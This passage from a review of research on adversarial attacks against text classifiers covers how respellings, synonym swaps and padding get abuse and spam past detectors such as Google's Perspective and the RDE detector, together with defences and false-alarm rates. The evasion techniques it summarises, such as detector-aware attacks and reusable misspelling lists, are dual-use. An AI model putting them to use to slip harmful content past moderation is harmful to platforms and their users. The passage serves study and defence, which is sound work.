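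This advantage is small, even though language models usually write fluently. Przybyła and colleagues point to the models' tendency to make things up and repeat themselves, as in "their sincerely-held belief beliefs". The search probably contributes too, because it takes a reworded sentence apart and keeps the pieces that affect the classifier, whether or not they still fit together. The models also tended to replace crude or sensitive words with euphemisms that didn't suit the style of the text, though a filter removed most of these.

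Using whole rewordings without taking them apart avoided the search and made the attack succeed more often, but preserved less of the original meaning. On propaganda, the success rate rose from 39% to 56%, while an automatic score for similarity in meaning fell from 0.71 to 0.54.

These ratings compare one altered text with another, so they don't measure how many of TREPAT's texts would pass as unaltered. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* reported high ratings for texts written by a language model, which suggests that more natural wording is possible. The language models in TREPAT are small by current standards, and a stronger one might make fewer of these mistakes.

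### Does careful wording pay?

Careful wording helps an attacker only if the texts that escape detection outnumber the successful attacks it loses. Yoo and colleagues measured both success and detection for four attacks on BERT. The table shows each attack's success rate multiplied by the share of its adversarial examples that a detector misses when it wrongly flags 10% of clean texts. The result is roughly the number of undetected errors per 100 attacked texts.

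| Attack | AG News, no detector | AG News, perplexity | AG News, RDE | IMDB, no detector | IMDB, perplexity | IMDB, RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 81 | 20 | 3 | 99 | 51 | 3 |
| PWWS | 57 | 17 | 6 | 97 | 60 | 12 |
| BAE | 14 | 10 | 0.5 | 64 | 47 | 4 |
| TF-Adj | 5 | 3 | 0.1 | 11 | 8 | 0.1 |

TF-Adj's texts are harder for a perplexity detector to catch, but TF-Adj produces so few that TextFooler still gets about six times as many past the detector on both datasets. TF-Adj's restrictions give it no advantage against RDE, which uses the classifier's internal features, and it has the fewest undetected errors of all the attacks. Judged by the number of undetected errors, TextFooler would therefore be the better choice for a spammer who sends thousands of messages. However, that number includes texts that no longer have the intended meaning, and someone with a single message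 that has to convince a reader would weigh the attacks differently.

### An attacker who knows the detector

TF-Adj avoids odd words but stops just past the decision boundary, where RDE can detect it. Yoo and colleagues also tested attacks that go further past the boundary. They assumed an attacker who knows that RDE relies on the classifier's features but has no access to the classifier's parameters. Their modified versions of TextFooler and PWWS kept substituting words after the label changed, until the classifier gave the wrong label a probability above 90%. The table shows each detector's AUC on IMDB before and after this modification.

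| Attack and victim | Perplexity | FGWS | RDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, BERT | 0.769 → 0.790 | 0.871 → 0.879 | 0.977 → 0.947 |
| TextFooler, RoBERTa | 0.784 → 0.844 | 0.880 → 0.905 | 0.986 → 0.929 |
| PWWS, BERT | 0.717 → 0.737 | 0.908 → 0.922 | 0.952 → 0.924 |
| PWWS, RoBERTa | 0.761 → 0.817 | 0.936 → 0.953 | 0.972 → 0.920 |

RDE's AUC fell by 2.8 to 5.7 points, where a point is 0.01. (The paper gives the largest fall as 5.0, but the AUCs it reports differ by 5.7.) Perplexity's AUC rose by 2.0 to 6.0 points and FGWS's by 0.8 to 2.5, because an attack has to replace more words to make the classifier more confident in its error. This also takes more queries, and TextFooler's average against RoBERTa rose from 625 to 786 per text. RDE remained the best of the three detectors except against PWWS on RoBERTa, where FGWS did better.

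To test how a defender could respond, Yoo and colleagues briefly retrained each classifier on 80 adversarial examples from the ordinary attacks, so that it became less certain about such texts. This brought RDE's AUC back up to between 0.942 and 0.956, even though the retraining used no examples from the modified attacks. RoBERTa's accuracy on the original task was 95.1% before retraining and 95.2% after.

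When Yoo and colleagues pushed the attack further still, to a probability of 99%, its texts could evade RDE. But the texts contained more grammatical errors, had higher perplexity and resembled the originals less. Yoo and colleagues argue that human readers or detectors based on language would catch them. Running both kinds of detector would therefore make it difficult for this attacker to escape detection, but it would also cause more false alarms.

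This last attack was meant to approximate an attacker with full access to the classifier, but it only raised the classifier's confidence and didn't target RDE's score directly. Both modified attacks also chose from candidate words that were often rare or wrong for the context. With a more fluent source of words, such as CLARE's, the same gain in confidence might add less perplexity, but these experiments don't measure how much less.

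## Evidence from deployed classifiers and real users

Most of the attacks described so far targeted classifiers that researchers had trained themselves on public reviews or news stories. There is less evidence about live services and the people who try to get past them, and much of it concerns misspellings rather than odd synonyms.

### Tests on live services

Perspective is a service by Google and its sister company Jigsaw that gives comments a toxicity score from 0% to 100%. Its developers define a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. They trained Perspective on comments rated by panels of ten people. It launched in February 2017, and Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) tried to fool it that same month in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*.

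Hosseini and colleagues took nine insulting phrases from Perspective's demonstration page and misspelled the insults or broke them up with dots or spaces. The toxicity scores fell from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%. For example, "It's stupid and wrong" scored 89%, but only 17% with "stuipd". The examples were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. The researchers also noticed that Perspective coped fairly well when they modified the toxic words at random. An attacker had to try several edits to find one that worked.

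However, an edit that worked in one phrase usually worked in others, so an attacker could compile a list of effective misspellings once and reuse it with few further queries. Perspective also gave high scores to harmless phrases that contained an insult, such as 83% for "It's not stupid and wrong". This suggests that the score depended more on single words than on the sentence.

The TextBugger attack on Amazon's sentiment service followed in 2018.

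Accounts of Perspective's progress differ. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) describes great improvement over the first three years, whereas *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports no significant improvement between the 2017 attack and the start of that project. The earlier paper examined a weakness on harmless comments that mention race, religion or gender, and the later one examined a weakness on negated insults. In *Critical Perspectives* (2023), Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins tested Perspective after a 2022 update, using kinds of toxic language that detectors had tended to miss, and still found serious gaps in several categories.

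The effect of a low score depends on how a platform uses it. The New York Times planned to use Perspective to flag comments for its human moderators. According to *Not-in-Perspective*, Perspective's documentation advises against fully automated moderation because the models make too many errors.

### How people respell words

In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected more than 600,000 respellings from 18 million sentences people had written online. Most of the sentences came from datasets of abusive comments, rumours and sensitive search queries.

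To find respellings, they adapted Soundex, a method for indexing surnames by sound. Soundex keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. The adapted version also treats look-alike characters as the letters they resemble and can keep more than the first letter. Two words count as variants if they have the same code and differ by only a few letters. This groups "dirrrty" with "dirty" and "demokRATs" with "democrats".

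People respell words for several reasons. "Dirrrty" adds emphasis and "demokRATs" adds an insult, and either might also slip past a filter. The collection doesn't record why people chose these spellings, so it can't show how many were trying to avoid detection.

Le and colleagues also checked how many of the misspellings generated by attack programs appear in real comments. They generated variants of five common offensive words and counted those that at least 50 people had used on Reddit. For news sites, they searched 34 million comments for variants of over 3,000 offensive words. The VIPER attack replaces letters with accented ones, and their own attack, ANTHRO, uses the collected respellings.

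| Attack | Variants found on Reddit | Variants found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |
| VIPER | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |

ANTHRO leads partly because its variants come from online comments. The low figures for the other attacks are more informative, because they show that users hardly ever write most of the misspellings researchers had used to imitate them.

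Crowdworkers and professional annotators then compared comments altered by ANTHRO with versions altered by TextBugger. They tended to judge ANTHRO's versions closer to the original meaning and more likely to have been written by a person. Some said a spelling looked like a real typo or kept the sound of the word, and others had seen similar spellings on Reddit or YouTube. The raters chose between two altered texts, so the result doesn't show whether people would mistake ANTHRO's comments for unaltered ones.

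Human respellings are also harder to correct than machine-generated ones. In attacks on BERT and RoBERTa across three datasets of abusive comments, ANTHRO and TextBugger both succeeded about 81% of the time after a filter removed accents and look-alike characters. Adding a spelling corrector lowered TextBugger's success rate to 66% but ANTHRO's only to 74%. The corrector had learned from common and artificial spelling mistakes, and people can always invent a new variant by repeating another letter.

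Training on real respellings helped more. When Le and colleagues retrained BERT on variants from a separate set of news comments, ANTHRO's success rate fell from 71–82% to 30–41%. Against a network that received only the sound codes, the rate was 2–15%. But that network was weak against an attack that could also use TextBugger's edits, because many of those edits change how a word sounds.

They also tested Perspective on 200 toxic comments. They report its precision, but precision would always be 1 on a set of purely toxic comments, so the figure is presumably the share that Perspective flagged. It was 0.95 for the original comments, 0.90 with a quarter of each comment respelled at random and 0.82 with half respelled. It fell to 0.12 against the combined attack, which searches for the most damaging spellings. If so, random respelling got few extra comments past the service, while a deliberate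 search got most of them through. The combined attack also changed 86% of the labels from Google's sentiment service and all of those from its topic service. These tests are at least four years old, and the services may have changed.

These comments suggest how real evasion differs from word substitution. Readers can recover "dirty" exactly from "dirrrty", but replacing "sweet" with "odoriferous" gives them a different word. Coded words, such as "unalive" for "kill", are closer to substitutions, but they work because readers have learned the convention. A search by sound can't find them, but once a coded word is common, a classifier can learn it too, from new training data.

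### Does an attack have to look natural?

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that researchers have been studying the wrong attacker. Someone who posts abuse wants to get past the filter and still convey the abuse. The number of visible changes doesn't matter if the reader still understands the message. Chen and colleagues therefore rank changing the label, preserving meaning and using few queries as primary goals, and grammar, fluency and small edits as secondary ones.

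They also point out that a user normally learns only whether a post got through, not the classifier's probabilities, and that few users can send hundreds of queries per message. They add that most users have no language model or synonym database, so they rely on simple tricks. In one example, PWWS made a crude joke incomprehensible by changing "toaster" to "wassailer", whereas a user would break up the swear word and add some friendly words at the end. Spammers padded their emails in much the same way in the 2000s.

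The ROCKET attack is designed to imitate such users. It combines simple misspellings with added harmless words and needs only the classifier's decision. The table shows success rates on five security-related tasks.

| Task | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy news | 0.4% | 1.3% | 7.0% | 0.2% | 7.2% |
| Unverified product reviews | 9.0% | 18.8% | 43.0% | 12.4% | 38.7% |
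| Hateful or offensive tweets | 10.4% | 9.9% | 56.8% | 85.4% | 72.4% |
| Spam emails | 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Sensitive business emails | 23.9% | 46.0% | 90.3% | 79.9% | 84.5% |

ROCKET had the highest success rate only on untrustworthy news, and only by a small margin. Its main advantage was that it needed fewer queries. It averaged 19 to 300 per text, depending on the task, compared with 139 to 4,336 for BERT-Attack. On tweets, both attacks that misspell words did far better than TextFooler and PWWS. An offensive word may have no harmless close synonym, but a misspelling can hide it.

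TextFooler's success rates are far below the 85% to 90% that Hauser and colleagues measured on news topics and restaurant reviews. If Chen and colleagues gave it only the classifier's decisions, as they recommend for realistic tests, it had no probabilities to guide its search. The classifiers were also very accurate before the attacks, at over 99% on spam and untrustworthy news, where no attack succeeded more than 7.2% of the time. Success on short film reviews therefore doesn't reliably predict how easily an attacker can get spam past a filter.

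Dyrmishi and colleagues, by contrast, argue that an altered text is no real threat if it has to convince people and fails to. They cite an attack on a fake-news detector that put the name "Donald Hobo" into a story. The detector accepted the altered story, but few readers would believe it.

Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news get a better response when they read naturally, and object only to putting naturalness first when it conflicts with other goals. How much naturalness matters depends on the writer's purpose, as it does with copied essays and pirated documents. A misspelled insult still hurts, but a fake review has to look like the work of an ordinary customer. Ordinary customers also make typing errors, so a misspelling may harm a fake review less than a bizarre synonym would. Neither paper measured whether readers believed altered fake news or acted on altered spam,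 which would be the most direct test.

Benchmarks have to take a position on this too. BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on classifiers that judge credibility, covers propaganda, false claims, rumours and partisan news. Its score for an altered text is the product of three numbers:

$$\text{score} = \text{label changed (0 or 1)} \times \text{similarity in meaning} \times \text{similarity in spelling}$$

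An attack that changes the label with a meaning score of 0.8 and a spelling score of 0.9 gets 0.72, the product of the two. The spelling score penalises visible edits, which Chen and colleagues consider secondary, but no factor measures whether the text would convince a reader. A fluent rewording can therefore score lower than a clumsy single-word swap.

### A defence based on what attackers must keep

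Work on harmful content has moved towards defences that don't depend on a particular kind of edit, because a defence against one kind may do nothing against another. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects earlier results on different attacks. In one study, look-alike and invisible characters cut a hate-speech classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. In another, replacing words with synonyms cut the AUC of a detector of machine-written text from 0.996 to 0.51, close to chance.

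Chai and colleagues start from two things that stay the same whatever the edit. The altered text must keep its harmful meaning, or the attacker gains nothing. The classifier must also have recognised the original, or the attacker would have had no reason to change it. Their method asks a language model for several rewordings of each incoming text and averages the classifier's probability of harm over all the versions:

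$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{m+1}\left(p(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} p(x_i)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the incoming text and $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are the rewordings. Suppose the classifier gives an altered threat a 20% probability of being harmful, but gives four rewordings 90%, 85%, 80% and 75%. The average of all five is 70%, so the service would still treat the threat as harmful. The full system combines several classifiers and gives more weight to predictions with higher estimated reliability. Chai and colleagues report better accuracy on hate speech, rumours and extremist content under attack.

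This resembles the averaging over random copies that Hauser and colleagues used, except that a language model makes the copies instead of random synonym substitution. It depends on the language model interpreting the text correctly and preserving its harmful meaning. A model that doesn't recognize a coded word may reword the message into something innocent. Przybyła and colleagues found that their models tended to soften crude language, and that softening would lower the average here.

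The method classifies text by whether it is harmful, not by whether someone has altered it, so unusual but harmless wording should pass. A detector that flags any text that looks altered is more likely to penalize writers who word things unusually, even when their text is harmless.

### How many alarms would be right?

A detector's precision falls when attacks are rare, as they may be on a real service. Let $\pi$ be the share of texts that are altered, $t$ the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate. The precision, or share of alarms that are right, is

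$$P = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1 - \pi) f}$$

Suppose a detector catches 97.5% of altered texts at a false positive rate of 10%. RDE, the detector that uses the classifier's internal features, did about this well on Yelp reviews altered by TextFooler or BAE. If 1% of 10,000 texts are altered, the detector catches 97 or 98 of the 100 altered texts but also flags 990 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are right.

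Lowering the false positive rate raises the share of alarms that are correct far more than catching the last few attacks does. With a true positive rate of 100%, that share would still be 9%. With a false positive rate of 1% and the original true positive rate, it would be about 50%. But a stricter threshold also misses more attacks. At a 1% false positive rate, FGWS, which looks for rare words, caught only about a third of the altered texts from some attacks. At that detection rate, about a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

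When Yoo and colleagues tested RDE on unequal numbers of adversarial and clean texts, its F1 against TF-Adj's attacks on BERT fell from 0.950 to 0.737 on IMDB. On AG News, where TF-Adj succeeds even less often, F1 fell from 0.954 to 0.474, although RDE still caught 96.6% of the adversarial examples. These figures imply that only about 31% of the stories it flagged were adversarial.

Real traffic would also include failed attacks, because an attacker who can't query the classifier freely will often fail. RDE has difficulty detecting many of these. A moderator may not care about them, since they don't cause a wrong label. But Yoo and colleagues point out that they can still matter to a company that collects reviews to learn what its customers think, because the text doesn't express a real customer's opinion. So whether flagging a failed attack counts as correct depends on what the service is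 for.

Sending every flagged text to a person wouldn't solve the problem if that person judged only whether the text looked altered. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers suspected about 60% of altered texts and 21% of clean ones. At those rates, moderators would confirm about 59 of the altered texts flagged in the example and 212 of the clean ones, so about 22% of the texts they confirmed would be altered. Even that figure is optimistic, because it is based on people and the detector making unrelated mistakes, when both may react to the same odd words. Moderators would do better to judge whether the text breaks the rules.

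A detector is more useful where attacks are common. If 30% of the texts in some group are altered, about 81% of the same detector's alarms are correct. Messages that a user resubmits with small changes just after a filter has rejected them might form such a group. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues similarly suggested blocking users for a while after several failed attempts. That relies on a pattern of behaviour and doesn't require the detector to judge a single text by its wording.

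### Who gets flagged by mistake?

The false positive rate averages over all writers, so it can hide large differences between groups. Suppose second-language writers produce 5% of the clean texts, and a detector flags 30% of theirs but only 9% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still about 10%, the usual setting in benchmarks, although second-language writers' clean texts are more than three times as likely to be flagged.

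Such differences are plausible because a learner of English may choose a synonym with the wrong sense or use the wrong verb form, and PWWS and TextFooler typically make the same mistakes. A dialect spelling or a technical term may be rare in the classifier's training data, so FGWS would try to replace it. Checking the classifier's response should prevent some false alarms, but it would help less if the unusual word expressed the writer's opinion, such as a dialect word for "excellent".

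These predictions are based on how the detectors work, not on measurements. Yoo and colleagues report results by dataset, attack and classifier, but not by writer. Results on professional news stories and English-language reviews are also weak evidence of how the detectors would perform on a service whose users write in many varieties of English.

The closest measured parallel is a different kind of error, found in toxicity classifiers. Early versions of Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments that mentioned certain identities. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* traces this to the training data, where most comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic. The labels were mostly correct, but the classifier learned to associate the identity words with toxicity. If an adversarial-text detector's clean training examples come mainly from fluent writers, it could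 similarly learn to treat rare words or awkward grammar as signs of an attack.

Repairing text before classification can also hurt honest writers. Hosseini and colleagues warned that a spell-checker in front of Perspective might increase false alarms. The spell-checker may replace a name or dialect word missing from its dictionary with an insult that the writer never used. To measure how often this happens, a service would need to collect clean texts from different groups of writers and calculate the false positive rate for each group.
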